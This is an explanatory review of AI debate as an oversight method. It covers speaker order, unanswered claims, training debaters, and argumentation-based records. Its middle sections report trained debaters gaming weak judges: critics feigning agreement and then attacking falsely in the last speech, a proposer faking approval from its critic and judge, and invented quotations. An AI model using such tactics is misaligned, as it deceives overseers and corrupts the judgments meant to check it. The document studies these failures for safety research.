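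Later rounds may add no new arguments or evidence. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the right answer often repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they could have presented new evidence. In one of Elasky and colleagues' logic debates, the critic misread a number in a correct grid. The proposer quoted the actual row, and the critic repeated its mistake. A judge then sees the claim restated near the end of the transcript, even though the proposer has already fully answered it.

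An extra speech may also change who speaks last, which might itself affect accuracy. Khan and colleagues judged every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped, because model judges tended to favour one position. Rahman and colleagues also found GPT-4o sensitive to speaker order when it judged debates about COVID-19 and climate. Elasky and colleagues kept the critic last in both the short and the long version by always showing the critic's speech after the proposer's when the two had spoken at the same time.

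Extra rounds can help some judges and hurt others. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the weaker judge became less accurate with more rounds, perhaps because it couldn't keep track of the argument. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, a weaker judge gained more from an added rebuttal, while judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were equally accurate with one turn or two. Those debaters had learned from judges' verdicts, which may have changed how they used later turns.

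Whether extra length seems to help can depend on the choice of score. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended its answers to the logic puzzles without an opponent, extra speeches reduced the judge's error rate from 37.0% to 30.3%, but the judge's macro-F1 also fell slightly, from 0.621 to 0.615. The speeches persuaded the judge to accept many more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The share of puzzles on which the judge approved a wrong answer rose from 16.0% to 27.7%, so a developer worried about rewarding wrong answers would conclude that the extra speeches hurt, despite the lower error rate.

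Software can also make accuracy appear to rise with more rounds. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes debates between pairs of model judges over up to three rebuttal rounds. When a very small model debated a much stronger one, accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher after the last round than after the first. But if the program couldn't read a model's verdict in the first round, it recorded the answer as A, and nobody had logged how often this happened. Part of the improvement might have come from models formatting their verdicts properly in later rounds.

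An experimenter could isolate the value of a reply by giving some judges a real rebuttal and others an equally long speech that neither added evidence nor answered the opponent. Elasky and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this design, because the judge already had all the evidence and the critic's first statement stayed the same. In that comparison, the remaining speeches, including replies, made little difference.

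### Counting the claims left unanswered

Readers can't tell from accuracy at each length how many claims went unanswered. Suppose both debaters make three new claims in every speech and, from the second round on, answer two of the three claims in the opponent's previous speech. After one round there are six claims, all unanswered. After three rounds there are 18, and the debaters have answered eight. The share of unanswered claims has fallen from 100% to 56%, but their number has risen from six to ten. If judges are equally accurate at both lengths, the unanswered claims may not have mattered, or the benefit of eight replies may have offset the harm from four more unanswered claims.

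None of these experiments counted unanswered claims. Khan and colleagues came closest, by reading every debate and consultancy that a human judge got wrong. Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 26% of those, the debater with the right answer hadn't responded adequately to the opponent's arguments, and in 67% that debater had chosen poor quotes (a debate could have both problems).

Khan and colleagues' label applies to a whole debate, so it is the same whether a debater missed one important claim or ignored everything. It doesn't separate weak replies from missing ones, and it leaves out claims by the honest side that the dishonest side never answered. It covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether poor replies made an error more likely.

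## Who speaks last when debaters are trained to win

When language models debate without being trained to win, speeches after the critic's first statement hardly change how often the judge is right. Training could make these later speeches matter more. Debaters who learn from verdicts may get better at exposing errors, but they also learn which speeches the other side gets no chance to answer.

Suppose a solution is correct, so the critic can only raise a false objection. The judge accepts it 30% of the time if the proposer can reply and 60% of the time if not. Training typically runs several debates on the same problem and compares the results. If the critic objects early in four of them and in the last speech in four others, its average reward is 0.45. The early objections average 0.15 less than that and the late ones 0.15 more, so the next version of the critic will wait more often, even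 if it doesn't understand the turn order.

A critic gains less by saving a true objection for the last speech than by saving a false one. If the judge would accept a true objection 90% of the time after a reply and 95% of the time without one, waiting adds only 5 percentage points. Training therefore encourages critics to delay false objections more strongly than true ones.

### Early training with simultaneous speeches

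In the first experiments on training debaters, neither side had the last word, because each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the opponent's. Anthropic described this work in 2023. It trained versions of its Claude 2 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't see. The judge was also learning, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make it more accurate.

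*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added a second turn in which both debaters, again speaking simultaneously, could respond to the opening arguments. Training an eight-billion-parameter model to win these debates made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, and the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Replies seemed to contribute little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy, which has no replies.

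The answers were assigned in both experiments, so training could improve only the arguments. In the 2026 experiments, the proposer writes its own solution to a problem, so the main question is whether training improves the solutions.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

In July 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, published an experiment in which critics learned to save their attack for the end. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems from the two hardest levels of a standard collection. The judge, which was not trained, was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and a copy of the original Qwen model in others.

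The two-turn debate consisted of a solution and a critique. The four-turn debate added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. For comparison, the MATS team trained a proposer with no critic, once using the judge's verdicts and once using the correct answers. They expected these runs to show the worst and best results debate training might achieve.

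With the Llama judge, solution accuracy in both debate formats ended up between that of the two comparison runs, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

After about 50 steps of four-turn training, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected many more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

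The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to say in its first critique that the solution looked correct, then condemn it strongly in its final speech. There it would repeatedly call the solution incomplete or short of a proof, often without a valid objection. The MATS team calls this a back-stab strategy.

The critic's early agreement left the proposer with nothing to rebut, so the proposer's only reply was wasted. Agreeing didn't reduce the critic's reward, which depended only on the final verdict. In the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, a critic who agreed had to keep that position for the rest of the debate. Without such a rule, a judge can't treat a trained critic's agreement as a concession.

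### Better solutions from a worse judge

The solutions kept improving while the judge rejected more of the correct ones. This is possible because training compares the proposer's attempts with one another. The MATS team ran eight debates on each problem and rewarded each solution by how far its score was above or below the average of the eight.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose half of the solutions are correct.

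| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 75% | 57.5% |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | 50 points | 15 points |

The later judge is much worse, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. Training therefore continues to favour correct solutions, though the smaller advantage makes the signal noisier. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied related debates in 2026, likewise argues that a judge can improve a proposer as long as the judge's scores favour correct answers on average.

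This protection would disappear if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything. Correct and wrong solutions would then earn the same reward, so the proposer could learn nothing from the verdicts.

By itself, the rise in accuracy is also weak evidence for debate, because accuracy rose in every run, including the one with no critic. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on the instructions for the proposer working alone. They also limited each piece of text, including the model's private reasoning, to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues think the problems would have been too easy for this model without that limit. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to solve problems in fewer tokens.

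### Repairs to the turn order

The MATS team blames two features of the game. The critic always gains by convincing the judge that the solution is wrong and gets no reward for honesty, and the critic also speaks last. The team suggests penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They hadn't tested either change and weren't sure whether fixing one problem would just expose another.

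The penalty would require an extra turn for the proposer, who currently can't respond to the final attack. Someone would also have to decide whether the critique was spurious. If the same weak judge decides, a proposer could learn to call every critique spurious, even accurate ones.

In the discussion under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky points out that simultaneous statements would stop the critic from adapting its last speech to the proposer's, but both debaters could still save an argument for the end. He proposes that every argument must appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. A critic who had accepted the original solution could then no longer attack it in the final speech. Developers would have to instruct or train the judge to enforce the rule. He also suggests letting a debater give up some reward for another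 turn, much like the fee for recursion in the OpenAI rules.

American policy debate restricts late arguments in a similar way and also changes the speaking order. The negative team speaks first in the rebuttals, so the affirmative team, which has to prove its case, gives both the first and the last speech of the round. In an AI debate, this order would give the proposer the last word. That would protect a correct solution from a false attack at the end, but it would also let the proposer defend a wrong solution with claims the opponent has no chance to answer.

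### Adding a critique and then a rebuttal

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published training runs that included both orders. They compared Alice's solution alone with a shorter debate that ends with Bob's critique and a longer one that ends with Alice's rebuttal. Their problems were harder than the MATS team's and similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters were a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

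Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.6% for the solution alone and 74.7% with a critique. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critique therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

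Her accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critique, her accuracy levelled off near the peak, which makes training with a critique much safer.

The judge also stayed more reliable with a critique. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone but stayed stable for much longer when Bob could reply.

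In one of their transcripts, Alice persuaded the judge of a wrong answer with no opponent to challenge her. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day and a secretary types whichever is on top. At lunch, a colleague who knows only that letter 8 has been typed wonders how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that the secretary always received letter 9 after lunch and typed it first, which gave 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. Alice's solution included imaginary comments in which Bob found no flaw and the judge approved. The real judge accepted it, although Bob could have exposed the mistake in a sentence.

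Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions by the time her solo training was 30% complete. It didn't appear late in her training with a critic, although she still took unjustified shortcuts.

### When the proposer got the last word

In preliminary runs with the usual judge, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from adding Alice's rebuttal. The critique had already kept the judge reliable. In one transcript, Alice solved a logarithm problem correctly, but Bob claimed she had mishandled the case where the first term of a sequence is zero. She had no turn to answer him, but the judge rechecked her algebra and rejected the objection.

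They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with the solution alone. The accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. Her solutions were nearly as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the usual judge and a critique.

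One math problem shows how the rebuttal could help. It involves two numbers, x and y, where y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. Alice solved it correctly. Bob told the judge to examine part of her calculus carefully, but didn't say what was wrong with it. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and that her analysis of it was correct, and the judge ruled for her. The judge might have ruled for her without this reply, but it could not have checked much of the calculation in 50 words.

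Some of the trained rebuttals were less restrained. Alice increasingly used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, and Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. The extra turn helped the judge even though neither debater had learned to argue honestly.

Telling Bob to be honest didn't prevent this. Kenton and colleagues usually instructed him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important errors. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, because agreeing with Alice helped her win and reduced his reward. Telling him instead to find the strongest evidence against her led to much the same behaviour.

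The judge therefore learns little from an attack by Bob. A concession would be more informative, but the reward has trained Bob not to concede.

### What the word limits protected and what they cost

The critic's advantage begins before the final speech. Kenton and colleagues explain in their account of the work that Bob sees Alice's solution and can adapt his critique to it, while Alice must write a solution that holds up against any critique he might choose. They consider this partly desirable because they discard Bob's speeches after training, so they can tolerate his dishonesty if the pressure makes Alice's solutions more accurate.

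In preliminary runs without word limits, though, Bob's critiques grew much longer, exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and he won on almost every problem. With nearly every solution losing, the rewards no longer trained Alice to be right, and the accuracy of her solutions collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words and penalised him in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning was not limited. Training patterns and peak accuracies were similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

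Bob still had the last word in debates without a rebuttal, but the limits worked by restricting what he could do with it. The judge was also warned in the instructions that Bob had been told to look for flaws even in correct solutions, which may have helped.

A short critique can be enough when the error is easy to isolate. In one problem, Alice tried to minimise a product of two sums. She found a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed the sum could reach it. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no set of positive numbers would give that value. The judge checked this at length and agreed.

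A subtle error may need more explanation than 150 words allow. Bob might have to define a term, show why a step fails and explain how the failure changes the answer. If he has room only for the first two, the judge may conclude that the mistake is harmless. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these limits keep the critic from arguing with enough nuance and clarity, and that they could hide real flaws.

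They didn't measure how many flaws went unexplained. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that the difference was small on these problems, but both limits may have excluded the same complicated objections. The unlimited runs can't show what those objections would have contributed because Bob used the space to manipulate the judge.

Even an honest critic might not persuade the judge by saying more. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not it favoured Alice, and he improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. Bob could often recognise an error but not persuade the judge of it, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

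### Selecting from many debates as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment studied the same three stages (solution, critique and rebuttal) without changing any model's weights. It generated many versions of each speech and favoured those that did best with the judge. This best-of-N selection lets researchers vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, and it is easier to set up than full training.

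For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering yes or no, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score.

To calculate the effect of selection, they ranked the N solutions from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). If someone draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the solution of rank r is

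(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and a single draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance, and the top ten together have an 89% chance. The researchers applied the same formula to the critiques, but favoured those that lowered the proposer's score. They then checked how often the selected solutions were correct.

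The main experiment covered only 28 problems from three sets, which were programming, visual grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The judge had to assess the proofs by reading them, without running the checker.

Selecting programs by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but made its programs less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy but made the proposer win more often, which suggests that the judge accepted more bad proofs.

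One plausible reason is that a proposer can defend a Lean proof by claiming that a particular rule exists in the software library or that a command completes the proof. The judge might not know whether this is true, and the critic has no later turn to object. In a programming rebuttal, the proposer can instead work through the code line by line using the critic's test case. Arcadia Alignment didn't test this explanation.

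### Was it just the extra text?

A debate gives the models more chances to work on a problem, so part of its benefit could come from extra computation. Arcadia Alignment tested this by letting the proposer think for as many additional tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal used. The proposer then submitted its solution without a debate.

Extra thinking by the proposer improved accuracy on all three sets. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, so the extra thinking can't explain all of debate's benefit there. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking did better than debate, so a developer with a fixed budget might get better proofs by spending it on the first attempt.

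The control doesn't separate the value of a reply from the value of giving the judge more to read.

Selecting the most damaging critiques also added little accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. In a later analysis in the discussion, averaging the judge's score over many critiques helped more, while selecting the harshest critique made little difference except on programming with a rebuttal. Some of an opponent's apparent benefit may therefore come from the judge seeing several assessments of the same solution.

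Those assessments were uneven in one programming example. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. For a centre connected to two other points, the formula gave 6. One critic also calculated 6 and found no problem, and the judge put the probability that the program was correct at 59%. Another critic said the answer should be 4, which lowered the judge's probability to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the second critic was right that the program was incorrect but gave the wrong number. A rebuttal that truthfully pointed out this arithmetic mistake could still mislead the judge into thinking the program was correct.

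### Why the three experiments differ

Under some conditions in all three experiments, a critique led to better solutions than a weak judge could produce alone. The experiments' results on later speeches conflict, but they also differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | MATS team | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Best-of-N selection |
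| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Harder competition mathematics | Programs, grid puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Judge | Llama 8B or Qwen 30B | Gemini Flash Lite, usual or weakened | Qwen 35B giving a one-word verdict |
| Limit on later speeches | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Last speaker in the longest debate | Critic | Proposer | Proposer |
| What happened in longer debates | The judge rejected more correct solutions | A rebuttal helped only the weakened judge | A rebuttal helped on two task sets and hurt on Lean |

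The errors favored the side that spoke last. When the critic spoke last in the MATS experiment, the judge rejected too many correct solutions. When the proposer spoke last in the Lean experiment, it won more often with less accurate proofs. But turn order can't be the whole explanation, because critics also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' shorter debates, and the judge remained fairly reliable.

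Word limits may explain much of that difference. The MATS critics had several times as much room for emphatic attacks, and the same problem appeared at Google DeepMind when critics had no limit. The judges differed too. Gemini Flash Lite could solve most of the problems itself and had room to reason, so it could better reject an unanswered objection. A rebuttal helped only after the researchers removed that reasoning.

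Elasky and colleagues found that untrained debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A rebuttal may be most useful to a judge who can't find the answer alone but can follow a specific correction. That would fit both the weakened Gemini judge and the failure on Lean, although nobody has tested both tasks with the same judge.

The clearest conflict is over how much it matters to train the critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics who didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that ordinary critics were nearly as useful as selected ones. Best-of-N selection may understate the value of training because it can only choose from speeches the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can gradually produce tactics that the original model almost never used, then apply them to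 every problem. A fixed critic might be adequate against a proposer picked from ten attempts but fail against one trained over thousands of debates to get past it.

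## Ways to mark and handle unresolved points

Whichever side speaks last can make claims that the other side has no turn to answer, and a judge who has only the transcript may not notice which claims went unanswered. Judges of competitive debates keep track of this on a flowsheet. The judge of an AI debate could be given a similar record.

### A record of claims and replies

For each claim, the record would give its maker, the turn, any reply and one of four statuses:

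- Refuted: the opponent replied, and the claim's maker accepted the reply or passed up a chance to answer it.
- Conceded: the opponent accepted the claim, or had a turn and enough room to challenge it and didn't.
- Disputed: the opponent replied, and neither side has given way.
- Unanswered for want of a turn: the debate ended before the opponent could reply.

These statuses describe what happened in the debate, so a refuted claim may still be true.

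Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a 40-tonne lorry can cross an old bridge. Alice says it can. They speak alternately, twice each:

1. Alice says that the bridge can carry 44 tonnes, which is the council's limit, and that engineers checked the whole bridge last year.
2. Bob says that the engineers checked only the deck, and that a 40-tonne lorry cracked the deck in 2019.
3. Alice accepts that the engineers checked only the deck, but says that the lorry in 2019 weighed 52 tonnes.
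4. Bob says that the council lowered the limit to 30 tonnes last month. He doesn't mention the 2019 lorry again.

| No. | Claim | Maker | Turn | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge can carry 44 tonnes, the council's limit | Alice | 1 | Claims 4 and 6 | Disputed |
| 2 | Engineers checked the whole bridge | Alice | 1 | Claim 3 | Refuted |
| 3 | Engineers checked only the deck | Bob | 2 | Alice agreed | Conceded |
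| 4 | A 40-tonne lorry cracked the deck | Bob | 2 | Claim 5 | Refuted |
| 5 | That lorry weighed 52 tonnes | Alice | 3 | None, though Bob had a turn | Conceded |
| 6 | The limit is now 30 tonnes | Bob | 4 | None | Unanswered for want of a turn |

A judge who treats every unanswered claim as conceded will accept claim 6 and rule for Bob. With the record, the judge can see that Bob's case now depends on claim 6 and that Alice had no turn to answer it. She might have said that the new limit is for a different bridge. Ignoring claim 6 and ruling for Alice would be reckless if the limit really is 30 tonnes. The sensible verdict is that the answer depends on the current limit, which somebody should check before the lorry sets off.

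The record also shows that Bob had a chance to mention the new limit in turn 2. This is mildly suspicious, though he may have only just found out about it.

Claim 5 counts as conceded because Bob said nothing, while Alice explicitly agreed to claim 3. The record should show this difference, since silence is weaker evidence than agreement. Some protocols discourage explicit agreement. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they were not allowed to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters that they could cede, challenge or ignore each objection, and that an opponent could keep raising an important unanswered objection.

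Those AI debaters could also revise their claims during the debate, so a record has to link each reply to the wording it answered. Otherwise, Alice could get Bob to concede a modest claim, reword it as a stronger one and keep the concession.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a ledger for AI coding agents that addresses a similar problem. When an agent claims that its tests pass, the ledger links the claim to a digital fingerprint of the code it covers and everything that code depends on. If any of this changes, the claim becomes stale, and nobody can accept it until the agent supplies new evidence. The software works out a claim's status from the full history each time rather than storing the status, so the status always matches the history.

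### Dung's rules for accepting arguments

Statuses are hard to work out by hand when replies have replies of their own. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to do this using only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give the rule for the most cautious version, called grounded semantics. If S is the set of arguments accepted so far, the next set is

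Γ(S) = {a : every argument that attacks a is attacked by some member of S}.

The calculation starts with no arguments accepted. Every argument that nothing attacks is accepted, and the arguments it attacks are rejected. Any argument whose attackers have all been rejected is then accepted too, and the process repeats until the set of accepted arguments stops changing. The remaining arguments are undecided. *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) gives a simple case in which two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, so both remain undecided.

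In the bridge debate, nothing attacks claims 3, 5 and 6, so the rule accepts them. Claim 3 defeats claim 2, claim 5 defeats claim 4 and claim 6 defeats claim 1, so Bob wins. If the debate had ended after turn 3, claim 1 would have survived and Alice would have won, because claim 5 would already have defeated claim 4, the only attacker of claim 1 at that point.

Following the rule therefore leads to the same mistake that the judge with no record made. Nobody can challenge a claim made in the last speech, so a judge following the rule always accepts it, and one relevant falsehood there can decide the debate.

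The result also depends on how the record represents the conflict. The claims that the limit is 44 tonnes and that it is 30 tonnes contradict each other. If the record treats each as an attack on the other, the rule leaves both undecided. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) treats conflicts this way when the two arguments are equally strong or nobody knows which is stronger.

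But some attacks undermine an argument that doesn't contradict them. Bob could have ended by saying that the 44-tonne limit applies only to lorries with six axles and that this one has five. Alice's earlier claims don't contradict this, so the rule would accept it. A debater who knew how the record worked would choose this type of attack for the last speech.

A designer could fix this by adding an imaginary reply to every claim marked as unanswered because no turn was left. The claim and the imaginary reply would attack each other, so neither could win. In the bridge debate, claims 6 and 1 would both become undecided.

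### Prakken's dialogue games

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) applies similar rules during the argument. Each move after the first must reply to an earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it. A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise, the move is out. The player who made the opening claim is winning whenever that claim is in, so readers can tell who is winning at any point.

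In Prakken's example, Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul says newspapers are unreliable about technology. Paul is now winning. Olga then says the car isn't safe because its top speed is very high. If they stop here, she wins with an argument Paul has had no chance to answer.

Prakken recognised that such dialogues often end because the players agree to stop or somebody else stops them. A stubborn player can always challenge another premise, so waiting for one side to give in could take forever. He proved that the winner is the player whom the underlying logic supports, but only if certain conditions hold, including that the players have made every relevant argument that follows from the premises already stated. This result doesn't help Paul if his reply to Olga requires a new fact, such as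 that the car has a speed limiter.

The 2008 model adds a judge, who can attack any argument after the parties have finished, including one that nobody disputed. In Prakken's example, a man says he was insane when he signed a contract. The other party's final argument is that they couldn't have known, because the man had always looked normal. The man doesn't answer this, but the judge rejects it because the other party might have found out by checking the court's register.

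This power is useful to a judge who knows about court registers, but the judge of an AI debate often won't know the subject.

### How well language models track an argument

A record can mislead the judge if its links are wrong. For example, if the model that compiles it misses a reply, an answered claim will look conceded.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of the arguments in a debate and asked them to identify which arguments attacked or supported which others. A link counted as correct only if the model named both arguments and the right relation. The F1 scores below are averages across four models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

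| Material | Arguments | No worked example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DebatePedia debates | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Even with an example, the models missed 44% of the links in the first act of the play, and 45% of the links they reported were wrong. They did better on shorter debates. Current models are much stronger, so a developer could probably get better results now, but comparable figures for the newest models are hard to find.

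Some 2026 work reports warning signs instead of overall accuracy. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), 17.75% of the attacks that a model found through ordinary prompting linked two arguments by the same speaker. A method that also used the model's internal probabilities reduced this to 7.17%. Most of these links were probably mistakes, though people do sometimes contradict themselves. Software could flag such links automatically.

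Models seem better at judging one pair of arguments at a time. *GRASP* (2026) describes a test of six models on 152 human-written point-counterpoint pairs. The models recovered these pairings when they judged individual attacks, but their direct rankings of arguments were unstable. The counterpoints were written as direct replies, so they may have been easier to match than replies in an ordinary debate.

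Checking every pair of arguments is also a large task. The European Parliament debates in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) contain between 107 and 198 arguments each. Checking each argument against all the earlier ones takes about 5,700 comparisons for the shortest debate and 19,500 for the longest. If a model got 1% of these wrong, it would make about 195 mistakes in the longest debate.

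*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a debating system that keeps notes much like a flowsheet. After each speech, it adds new claims as "proposed" and relabels any that the opponent has answered as "attacked". It uses these notes to plan its next speech. In full debates using Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46% of audience votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards a rival system. This shows that the whole system was persuasive, not that its notes were accurate. The two labels can't distinguish a claim that the opponent ignored from one made in the last speech.

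Formal rules don't reliably improve verdicts either. Han and colleagues tested two systems that build a network of arguments and calculate the strength of each argument. On six sets of debates and discussions, one system reached 78.4% accuracy and the other about 65%, compared with 74.4% for a language model that judged the material directly. Accuracy usually meant identifying who had won or changed people's minds, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether formal rules help a judge find the truth.

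Developers can avoid much of the tracking problem by making debaters label every reply with the number of the claim it answers, as Prakken's games do. Software can then record who made each claim, in which turn, and whether the opponent had another turn afterward. Someone still has to decide whether the reply addresses the claim, because a debater could make a claim look answered by attaching an irrelevant remark to it.

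An easier option is to tell the judge to look for missing replies. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* instructs a model judge to note dropped arguments and lists ignoring them as a common error. Such instructions could make the problem worse if the judge doesn't know which claims the opponent had a turn to answer.

### Restricting the final speeches

American policy debate bars new arguments from the last four speeches. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky suggests a version of this rule for AI debate that would still allow arguments responding to something new. He suggests that a recursive debate could use a similar rule requiring each argument to contest the latest claim directly.

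In the bridge debate, his rule would exclude claim 6, because Alice gave the 44-tonne limit in turn 1 and Bob could have answered it in turn 2. This stops critics from saving their attack for the end, as the critics in the MATS team's experiment learned to do. But if Alice had first mentioned the limit in turn 3, Bob could have made the same unanswerable claim under the rule.

A ban also excludes true claims that a debater discovers late. In Prakken's contract case, the judge refuses to consider a laboratory report showing that a document was forged, because the report arrived after the deadline. A court may accept this for the sake of a fair procedure, but it is harder to accept when the aim is to find out whether an AI system's answer is safe to use.

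Debaters would also adapt to the ban, perhaps by putting every possible objection into their opening speeches, so that the opponent has too many to answer, or by disguising new claims as replies. Some existing instructions encourage late claims. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues told debaters that they would gain points for introducing new arguments and lose points for repeating old ones. A developer who adopted a ban would have to change such incentives.

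Simultaneous final speeches are fairer, but they don't reduce the number of unanswered claims. If Alice had spoken at the same time as Bob in turn 4, the judge would have had to assess her new claims as well as claim 6. Simultaneous speeches therefore work best with a ban on new claims.

### Granting one more reply

The judge could instead give Alice another turn, on claim 6 only. This resembles the compulsory extra round proposed for judges who stop early, but adds less text because it covers only the marked claim. If she accepts the new limit, the debate is over, and if she says the notice concerns another bridge, the judge at least learns what the dispute is about.

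Her reply may be false, and Bob has no turn left to answer it. In the 2026 experiments, rebuttals helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

In Prakken's 2008 model, the judge checks after each turn whether the moves were allowed, and can then end the discussion or give the next turn to whoever is losing. This prevents a debater from winning just by speaking last, unless the judge ends the discussion before the other side can reply. The debate could also go on for a long time.

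Tiwari and colleagues limit how long a reviewer and a coding agent can argue over a claim. When the reviewer objects, the agent must either accept the objection or name the concrete harm that the requested change would cause. After three objections to the same claim, the software sends the dispute to a person. A debate could use a similar limit, or penalize extra turns as in the recursion payments proposed at OpenAI.

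A debater could still end with more new claims than the opponent can answer in a single reply. The protocol would then have to give the opponent more room or let the judge choose the claims that matter most.

### When a few fact checks mislead the judge

Software can settle some open claims without another speech, for instance by running a program or finding a quotation. But a 2026 experiment with Llama models suggests that a judge who can check only a few facts may do worse than one who can't check any.

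The experimenter wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each debate had three rounds. The judge couldn't see the descriptions, but could ask another model whether they supported a statement. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

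The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two questions, the larger judge's errors rose from about 6 to 30 in 318 debates, and the smaller judge's from about 59 to 83. The last row covers only 39 debates, where the original error rate of 1.9% would produce fewer than one mistake on average, so its zero errors don't show that twenty questions are better than none.

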